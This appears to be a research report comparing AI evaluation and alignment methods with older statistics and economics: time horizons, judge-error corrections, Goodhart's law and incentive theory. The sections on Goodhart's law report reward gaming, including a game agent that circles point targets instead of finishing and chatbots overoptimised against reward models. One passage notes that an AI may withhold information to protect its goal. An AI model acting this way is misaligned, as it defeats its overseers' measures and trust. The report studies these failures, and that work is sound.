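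Human time is a good overall predictor of how difficult METR's tasks are for AIs. Liu and colleagues estimated the tasks' difficulties with Birnbaum's model, using only AIs' successes and failures, and compared them with METR's times. A linear fit between difficulty and the logarithm of human time had an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. They used this fit to estimate human times for other benchmarks and found that AIs' time horizons doubled about every six months. This supports METR's trend, though the conversion into minutes relied on METR's own timings, and a high R² doesn't rule out a range of human times over which difficulty barely changes.

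The relationship is much weaker in other kinds of work. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AIs' answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task from across the US economy. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. A tenfold increase in a task's length lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points from its average of 60%. With the slope of 0.8 per doubling in the example above, the success rate would have fallen to about 10%. In roughly half the job families, length had no statistically significant effect.

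A time horizon carries little information when the curve is this flat. The line fitted by Mertens and colleagues implies a 50% horizon of about 100 hours but an 80% horizon of under three seconds.

Some of the flatness may come from the method. The workers reported how long each task takes, and random errors in such reports make any relationship look weaker. A single written answer is also a different test from hours of autonomous programming. The study is good evidence against applying a software horizon to other jobs, though it doesn't refute METR's results for software. It also doesn't imply that progress is slow, since the best AIs' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to over 70% between spring 2024 and autumn 2025.

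### An index without minutes

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't use human time at all. Epoch AI, a research organisation, computes it from scores on many benchmarks, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The expected score of AI m on benchmark k is

1 / (1 + exp(−aₖ(Cₘ − Dₖ))),

where C is capability, D is difficulty and a is a slope. This is Birnbaum's formula with whole benchmarks in place of questions, and Ho and colleagues call their model "similar in spirit" to IRT. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 AIs on 38 benchmarks. Few AIs had taken all of them, but enough had taken several to put the rest on one scale.

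The scale's origin and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and warns that the values are "meaningless by themselves". A score of 140 is halfway between the two, but it doesn't indicate what work an AI could do. To interpret the scores, Ho and colleagues related them to METR's horizons and found a close fit (R² = 0.85). When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon.

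The index can add a new, harder benchmark without anyone timing people on it. This makes it easier to extend now that METR has run short of long tasks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test outdated AIs, uses the index. The audit's first two main results kept the same direction when it replaced the index with a competing one, which covered 55% of the 18,574 papers.

When an analysis uses whole-benchmark scores, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves makes it count about twice as much, although the questions are the same. Modeling individual questions would avoid this problem, but many developers publish only total scores.

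The assumption that one number describes an AI's capability is also only roughly true. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second dimension in the scores, which he called "Claudiness". Models that rank high on it are good at programming but poor at vision and mathematics. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) separates four abilities and adds human comparison groups. By its estimate, AIs had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning by summer 2026, while human experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence.

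### Newer uses of IRT

Researchers are now adapting more psychometric methods to AI. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the length of an AI's written reasoning like the time a student spends on a question. In data from more than 80 open AI models on mathematics benchmarks, more capable models tended to write more, so length helped to estimate ability. The paper also gives a rigorous proof that the data identify its model's parameters, which the psychometric models it builds on lacked.

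Takayama and Shimizu use the probability an AI assigns to the right answer, a kind of data that human exams rarely provide. Their method combines these probabilities with right-or-wrong results, since only the latter are available for many AIs. When they applied it to MMLU results from two public sources, estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two ways of running the test, so an AI's estimated ability depends partly on the testing procedure.

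Two other papers from November 2026 question the assumption that a test item has one fixed difficulty. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* draws on a 2021 psychometric model to study how particular AIs interact with particular items. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* studies the related problem of items that function differently across groups.

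### What METR traded for minutes

METR openly borrowed from item response theory (IRT) and described its changes more carefully than did most other researchers in this report who borrowed existing methods. Epoch AI also acknowledged the resemblance to IRT.

METR showed that AIs do worse on longer tasks, but its simplified model takes difficulty directly from human time, so it can't check where equal ratios of time stop meaning equal steps in difficulty. METR's chart had been influencing AI policy debates for more than a year before anyone published where this happens. METR also gave up the standard tools for working out which tasks a test needs, and then ran short of tasks for the strongest AIs.

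Expressing ability as a time horizon gave researchers a unit that people outside the field understand. A 32-minute horizon is much easier to picture than an ability of 2.6, and it is a fairly accurate description on software tasks. Psychometricians also gain a way to observe consistency directly, because researchers can run an AI on the same question eight times from a fresh start, whereas a student would remember the question.

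## Error bars, automated graders and survey sampling

A benchmark score depends on which questions its developers happened to include, and often on an AI that marks the answers. Pollsters and epidemiologists, who rely on samples of people and tests that are sometimes wrong, found solutions to similar problems decades ago.

AI developers have usually reported scores as plain percentages, with the highest in bold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes this as a "highest number is best" mentality and says that researchers writing about evaluations have largely ignored other sciences' work on analysing and planning experiments. Miller, who works at Anthropic, set out to apply that work to evaluations.

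### When 1,000 questions are worth 270

Miller's starting point is to treat a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share s of n independent questions right, the *standard error* of its score, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample to another, is

√(s(1 − s)/n).

A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 77.5% to 82.5%.

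But questions often come in groups. A reading test might ask ten questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. If each group has m questions, and scores within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average score is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which survey statisticians call the *design effect*. With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, it is 3.7. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it nearly doubles, and the interval widens to about 75–85%. The 1,000 questions provide only as much information as 270 independent ones.

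Social scientists estimate this effect from the data with *clustered standard errors*, and Miller applied them to results from Anthropic's models. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on translations of the same problem, so the example above is realistic. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was 3.05. Repeated runs on the same METR task are also correlated.

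### Comparing two models

Two models that answer the same questions tend to find the same ones hard. Miller therefore recommends subtracting their scores question by question, because the variance of the difference is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If the variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, this is half of what it would be if the models had answered separate sets of questions. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, which is an arithmetic slip.)

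The same variance determines how many questions a benchmark needs. Experimenters call this calculation *power analysis*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, one needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / δ²

questions. Miller gets 969 for a difference of 3 points and recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. With the slip corrected, the answer is 727. Both figures assume that the researchers know each model's exact probability of getting each question right. If they have only one sampled answer per question, Miller's other assumptions lead to about 3,600 questions. Asking each question several times brings the number down.

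### Perfect scores on small tests

These intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that the theorem often needs thousands of observations, while specialised benchmarks may have only tens or hundreds of questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They did so less often with fewer questions, and clustered standard errors also failed.

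The problem is clearest when a model gets everything right. If it answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never fail. Using a method Edwin Wilson published in 1927, the interval for the model's accuracy runs from 84% to 100%. This matters for safety tests, where developers hope to see no failures. If a model behaves well in 100 independent trials, Wilson's interval for its failure rate still extends to 3.7%.

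Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, and the two are almost identical for a score of 20 out of 20. For small sets of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave the right coverage. Their main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because the team drew the true scores from the distribution that these methods assume. But when the team varied that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation.

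Only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers reported any statistics, according to a finding cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). There are signs of improvement. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025), a review of programming benchmarks, counted 31 benchmarks in 2023 whose developers repeated their experiments, 79 in 2024 and 111 in 2025, although the counts would also rise if there were simply more benchmarks. The US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute have proposed guidelines recommending confidence intervals and steps to reduce the errors of AI judges. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which covers how to plan the precision of evaluations, cites econometricians on clustered errors and medical statisticians on trials that randomise whole groups of patients.

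### One judge and 400 audits

An error bar measures only sampling error. If an AI judge is too lenient, adding more questions will shrink the error bar, but the estimate will still be wrong.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. The developers also draw 400 other answers at random from the same source and have people check them. The judge passes 81% of these and people pass 74%, so the judge is 7 points too generous. Subtracting this from its overall pass rate gives

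80% − (81% − 74%) = 73%.

This is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They had scientific data in mind, such as satellite-based predictions of deforestation that researchers can check against a few field visits. In one test, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with PPI and 449 without it.

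Survey statisticians call the same formula the *difference estimator*, and Claes Cassel and colleagues wrote about it in 1976. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite Cassel's group and write that their own estimate of an average "is the difference estimator", though they give the judge's average error a new name, the "rectifier".

The design is older than the formula. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) traces it to *double sampling*, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1938. An investigator measures something cheap in a large sample and something expensive in a small one, then uses the relation between them. Suppose that of the 400 audited answers, the judge passed 36 that people failed and failed 8 that people passed. People then passed 88.9% of the answers that the judge passed and 10.5% of those it failed. Applying these rates to the 10,000 answers gives

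0.8 × 88.9% + 0.2 × 10.5% = 73.2%.

In 1994 James Robins, who also helped to found causal mediation analysis, published a more general method with Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao. For an average over T answers, their *augmented* estimator can take the form

(1/T) Σ [fᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − fᵢ)],

where fᵢ is the judge's verdict on answer i, Yᵢ is the human verdict, Rᵢ is 1 if someone audited the answer and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of an audit. When every answer has the same chance of an audit, this is the judge's average verdict minus its average error, as in PPI. The general version also lets developers audit suspicious answers more often. An answer that had a 10% chance of an audit counts ten times, which makes up for the similar answers that nobody checked. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite the 1994 paper, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) likewise describes PPI as a special case of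 the augmented estimator.

PPI isn't always worth using. If people and the judge disagreed on more than about 19% of the audited answers, with the same pass rates, PPI would be less precise than the 400 human verdicts alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by multiplying the judge's figures by a number λ:

74% + λ(80% − 81%).

With λ = 1 this is PPI, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's scores. The best value here is about 0.75. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) identifies PPI++ with the generalised regression estimator, another standard tool in survey statistics.

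### A correction from disease testing

Epidemiologists have a different method. To find out how common a disease is from an imperfect test, they use the test's *sensitivity* (the share of sick people it detects) and its *specificity* (the share of healthy people it clears). For an AI judge, these are the shares of good answers it passes and of bad answers it fails. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge's pass rate is

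p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a pass rate of 80%, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, the true rate is 0.50/0.65, or about 77%.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied this correction to AI judges and credited Rogan and Gladen. They also adapted a 2014 confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity, and worked out how to divide a labelling budget between good and bad answers.

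The 400 audited answers imply a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 65%, so all the methods can be compared on the same data.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80.0% | ±0.8 points |
| 400 human verdicts alone | 74.0% | ±4.3 points |
| PPI | 73.0% | ±3.3 points |
| PPI++ | 73.2% | ±3.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 72.4% | ±4.7 points |

The uncorrected judge has the smallest margin of error but the worst estimate. The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge, because it uses the audited answers only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores that people passed 74% of them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the audited answers are chosen at random.

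This helps explain a result from Lee and colleagues, who tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the judges was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on human labels alone. By the paper's formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can help. This result applies to the Rogan–Gladen correction, and PPI++ could still have gained some precision from the same judges. On an easier benchmark, even a small model was accurate enough.

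### When the judge's errors shift

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the audited answers come from a different source than the answers being scored. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, and developers audited it on an old model that is right 50% of the time. The judge passed 62.5% of those answers, which is 12.5 points too many. A new model is right 90% of the time, and the judge passes 88.5% of its answers. PPI subtracts the old 12.5-point error and gives 76%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 90%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

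But a new model may make different mistakes. Suppose both models are right 75% of the time, and the new model's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity falls to 50%. The judge now passes 83.8% of the new model's answers. With the old audit, PPI gives 80% and Rogan–Gladen 83%. Both are too high, and the error can't be detected from the judge's verdicts alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one audit for several models assumes the judge behaves the same way on all of them. The safest solution is to audit a random sample of the answers being evaluated.

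Even then, whoever writes the judge's instructions should not tune them on the audited answers, because the judge would look better on those answers than on the rest and the correction would be too small. A survey-sampling paper, *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026), studies the statistical dependence that arises when the data used to train a predictor overlap with the data used to correct it, and notes that PPI can have the same problem.

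Another weakness of Rogan–Gladen is that it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses. When this divisor is close to zero, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the corrected rate. The corrected rate can also be negative, which is impossible for a true rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of systems that recommend products and films, one specificity estimate rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which the judge flagged no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. Rogan–Gladen cannot recover defects from a judge that never reports any. PPI would return the human defect rate if the reviewers had checked a random sample.

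With a good judge and enough labels, the correction works well, and it can greatly change the estimated rate of a rare event. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With those values, the correction barely changes a raw rate of 20% but lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

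### Credit where it was due, mostly

Miller borrowed openly from the social sciences and experimental design. Lee and colleagues openly borrowed Rogan and Gladen's work and extended it. PPI extends the difference estimator under a new name. The 2023 paper identifies PPI's basic formula as that estimator, so the formula was not a rediscovery.

One part of that paper comes closer to a rediscovery. Angelopoulos and colleagues invert a table of the classifier's error rates to count plankton in a year when they were more or less common than in the labelled data. With two categories, this gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate. They cite a 2018 machine learning paper for earlier work on the problem, but don't cite Rogan and Gladen or Neyman. This doesn't show whether they knew the older papers.

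The main harm was delay. For years, developers compared models on differences that may have been noise, although the formulas were already in textbooks. Some of what survey statisticians know still hasn't reached alignment research. Mozer mentions their diagnostic checks and their theory of how best to allocate a labelling budget. Chen and colleagues found few direct comparisons between PPI and the epidemiologists' methods, and attribute this to the separation between the research communities.

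PPI, in turn, extended the difference estimator to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, with guarantees that hold however the predictions were made. It also came with easy-to-use software. Survey statisticians have begun to cite it and borrow from it.

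## Goodhart's law, regression to the mean and incentive theory

The corrections for an AI judge's errors assume that nobody is optimising against the judge. When developers train a model to score well with a judge or reward model, they push it towards answers that the scorer overrates. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle targets that gave points and never finished the race.

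Alignment researchers call this kind of failure *Goodhart's law*, usually in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording dates from the 1990s. The older claims behind it are more specific, and they differ from one another.

### Three claims and four variants

In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about monetary policy and observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more people will manipulate it, and the more it will distort whatever it was supposed to monitor.

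In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why such regularities break. Past data might show that unemployment is low when inflation is high. But if a government raises inflation to lower unemployment, firms and workers come to expect the higher inflation and change their decisions, so the old relationship no longer holds. Lucas proposed modelling the preferences behind people's decisions, because those preferences should stay the same when policy changes. Economists use dynamic discrete choice models for the same reason.

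In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimising a measure can fail, each with an older counterpart.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | Regression to the mean |
| Extremal | The highest scores lie outside the range where the measure was reliable | The danger of extrapolating from a fitted curve |
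| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing the goal | Confounding, and in part the Lucas critique |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure for their own ends | Campbell's law and incentive theory |

An instrument that reads too low in very strong winds illustrates the extremal variant. A teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything illustrates the causal variant. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial variant with the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began to breed the snakes.

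"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" connects the adversarial variant to Campbell's law and mentions the Lucas critique in a footnote. The regressional variant has the closest counterpart, regression to the mean, but the paper cites none of the statistical literature on it, only a 2014 blog post by Gregory Lewis, "Why the tails come apart".

### The best of 1,000

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The score is U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is an error. V and X are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

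1. The variance of U is 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41.
2. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.
3. V and X have the same distribution, so on average they contribute equally to any given total. The winner's expected true value is 2.3.

The developer gets an answer whose expected value is half its score, even though the errors average zero over the 1,000 answers. Choosing by score is still better than choosing at random, which gives an expected value of 0, though the truly best answer has an expected value of 3.24.

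With other variances, the normal model gives

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Francis Galton described *regression to the mean* in the 1880s after noticing that the children of very tall parents tend to be closer to average height. In 1971 three petroleum engineers described a related effect in auctions for drilling rights, now known as the *winner's curse*. The highest bidder is often the company that most overestimated the oil. In decision analysis, *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimate will on average be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest is on average 0.85.

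Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to replace each estimate, before comparing the options, with the expected true value given that estimate. In the normal model, the formula above gives this value. The winner's corrected score is then 2.3, so there is no disappointment on average.

The correction can change which option wins only when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, answer A scores 4 with an error variance of 3, and answer B scores 3 with an error variance of 1. The corrected values are 4 × 1/4 = 1 for A and 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for B, so the developer should choose B.

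Statisticians have rediscovered this too. Andrew Gelman recalls in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that he published much the same idea with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007, a year after Smith and Winkler and independently of them. Other researchers had cited the paper only three times, and Gelman partly blames its obscurity on its dull title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees".

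### When the error has heavy tails

Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), call regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat because one can "just use Bayes!" But the correction depends on the distribution of the errors, and with some distributions, extreme scores are almost useless.

When an answer scores 10 and errors are normal, an even split (V = 5, X = 5) is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If the error instead follows Student's t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, whose density falls only as 1/x³ for large x, a true value of 0 and an error of 10 is more than 30,000 times as likely as the even split.

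Under this distribution, a score of 3 implies an expected true value of about 0.9, but a score of 10 implies only about 0.3. Beyond a certain point, selecting from more answers lowers the expected true value, which is about 0.12 for the best-scoring of 1,000 answers and about 0.004 for the best-scoring of a million.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved general versions of both cases for errors independent of true value. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has sufficiently lighter tails, the expected true value of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tails are light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly found that when the error follows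 a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

Developers rely on RLHF's penalty for departing from the original behaviour to limit such failures. The standard measure of that departure is the *KL divergence*, Σ P log(P/Q), where Q is the original probability of each answer and P is the new one. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can reach any average score while keeping this divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

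In the example with 2 degrees of freedom, errors above 1,000 occur about once in two million answers. If the chatbot instead produced such answers once in a thousand times, its average score would rise by more than 1, with a KL divergence of less than 0.01. It would otherwise behave as before, so the average true value of its answers would hardly change. With normal scores of variance 1, raising the average by 1 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5.

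Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. The scores looked roughly normal in most of their samples, and one sample was ambiguous. They then searched for strings that one of the models would score very highly. The best string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence while raising the average score by less than 0.03. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to have been a problem for these two models. The guarantee for light tails also requires independent errors, which they consider unlikely in practice, so they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

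### Measuring over-optimisation

The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models and recorded how the gold score changed.

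They optimised in two ways, by picking the best of n answers and by reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

- best of n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the size of the small reward model and its training data. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the first curve peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

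Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores, but the small models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues used the regression formula to interpret their curves. If normal, independent error were the only problem, the gold score would keep rising with the small model's score, but more slowly. The gold score fell instead, so there had to be another cause. They mainly suspected extremal Goodhart, because optimisation had pushed the chatbot towards answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The experiment can't show what happens when the labels themselves misrepresent what people want.

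*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that the overoptimization curve from reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. According to its theory, the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The theory treats the task as choosing among normal draws, as in the example of the 1,000 answers. The expected best of n draws grows roughly like √(2 log n), and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. If all of those answers are relevant, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the theoretical limit on the gain by only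 about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gold scores, although for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about as well. They didn't test it on human preferences or on chatbots trained by reinforcement learning.

Other researchers have looked for better safeguards. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed penalising changes in the situations an AI brings about instead of changes in its actions. Kwa and colleagues point out that this doesn't solve the problem of heavy tails if the penalty is still a KL divergence. Audrey Huang and colleagues studied pessimistic scoring, which lowers an answer's score when the reward model's estimate is uncertain. This resembles Smith and Winkler's correction, since both discount unreliable high scores.

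### Teachers, tests and omitted goals

Economists study a related problem called the *principal–agent problem*. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent whose interests may differ. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but miss things like curiosity and creative thinking, and teachers have limited time and attention.

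In their model, the agent chooses an effort t₁ on the measured task and t₂ on the unmeasured one, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are how much the principal gains from a little more effort on each task. The subscripts on C denote second derivatives, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the agent withdraws from the second task for each extra unit on the first. Suppose an extra hour is worth 3 on basic skills and 5 on creative thinking, and each extra hour on basic skills takes 0.6 hours from creative thinking. The formula gives 3 − 5 × 0.6 = 0, so the school should pay no bonus, however accurate the test. If the teacher withdrew 0.8 hours, the best bonus would be negative.

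Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that a fixed wage is best when the agent can move effort freely between the tasks and the work is worthless without the unmeasured part. They assumed that people do some work without a bonus. Another remedy they proposed is to split the job, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a similar problem with a robot as the agent. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so improving one attribute eventually requires giving up another.

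Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total value of 16, and its objective contains only the first two. As it shifts resources towards them, the total first rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when the first two equal 7.07 and the others equal 0.

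If the omitted attributes can fall far enough below zero, the loss has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens for every incomplete objective when, roughly speaking, moving too far in any direction leads to a state of the world that is either impossible or undesirable. They suggest that the robot leave the omitted attributes unchanged, or that people regularly revise its objective. Combining the two leads to the best possible outcome in theory, but it is hard to tell a robot to preserve things that nobody has listed.

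### Where the comparison with employees fails

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrowed openly from economists' and lawyers' work on *incomplete contracts*, contracts that don't specify what should happen in every situation. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee everything and some outcomes are impossible to verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, and that designers should plan for this instead of treating each case as an accident. They also apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to self-driving cars. Because speed is easy to reward but considerate driving isn't, designers may do better to reward speed less than they could.

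But employees follow norms that their contracts leave out, and an AI may not. Suppose a company pays a worker for every box they carry across a room, and one day there is a vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom fill in the missing terms. A robot with the same reward has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to consult such outside norms.

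A fixed wage also works only because employees have some motivation of their own. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has no such motivation, so weakening its reward would not make it look after the omitted attributes. Chatbots may fall between the two. They start RLHF with behaviour learned from human writing, and a strong penalty for departing from that behaviour is a bit like a small bonus for a teacher who already cares about creative thinking.

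The source of the conflict differs too. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) points out that in economic theory, a principal who has all of the agent's information can write a contract that fully controls the agent, even if the two want different things. But an AI's designer could observe everything it does and still fail to specify the right goal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) traces misalignment to this difficulty, since the AI has no values before its developers give it an objective. AIs could still come to resemble employees more closely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that once an AI's goal differs from its designer's, the AI may withhold information to protect that goal, and economists have studied such behaviour for decades.

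### An old effect under a new name

Regressional Goodhart is regression to the mean under a new name. Alignment researchers had access to the older work, because Luke Muehlhauser had explained Smith and Winkler's result on the forum LessWrong in 2011, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The work on incomplete contracts openly borrows from economics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem extends the economics of incentives. They don't cite Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper, but Hadfield-Menell knew it, having discussed it in 2018.

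Using the name "Goodhart's law" for all the variants has made it easier to overlook that they need different remedies. Shrinking a score towards the mean corrects for lucky errors but doesn't stop people from gaming the measure. The correction also requires knowing how reliable each score is, and a standard reward model outputs only the score.

Alignment research's contribution here is mostly experimental. Gao and colleagues chose the true objective themselves, so they could measure it while optimising against its imperfect substitute as hard as they liked, whereas a school can't test a hundred different bonuses on the same teacher and then look up how much the pupils really learned.

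## How the cases compare and why earlier work was missed

Regressional Goodhart is one of ten fairly clear matches between newer AI methods and older results. Only two of the ten look like rediscoveries.

| Older result | Newer work | Relation | Main loss | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent, Vallet and colleagues, 1989 | Belkin and colleagues, 2019 | Rediscovered | Known ways to lower the error peak | Evidence from more kinds of model |
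| Effective parameter count, Cleveland, 1979 | Maddox and colleagues, 2020 | Borrowed and extended | An exact link to prediction error | A count for deep networks |
| Influence functions, Hampel, 1974 | Koh and Liang, 2017 | Borrowed in part | The conditions behind the formula | Use on models with billions of parameters |
| Paired comparisons, Bradley and Terry, 1952 | Reward models, Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Borrowed in part | Criticism from 1960, and models of differing tastes | Scores for text nobody has judged |
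| Dynamic discrete choice, Rust, 1987 | Maximum-entropy IRL, Ziebart and colleagues, 2008 | Rediscovered | A full account of which rewards fit the same behaviour | Scale, and a second argument for the softmax |
| Causal mediation, Robins and Greenland, 1992 | Activation patching, Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Borrowed in part, later renamed | The distinction between two indirect effects | Effects measured without untestable assumptions |
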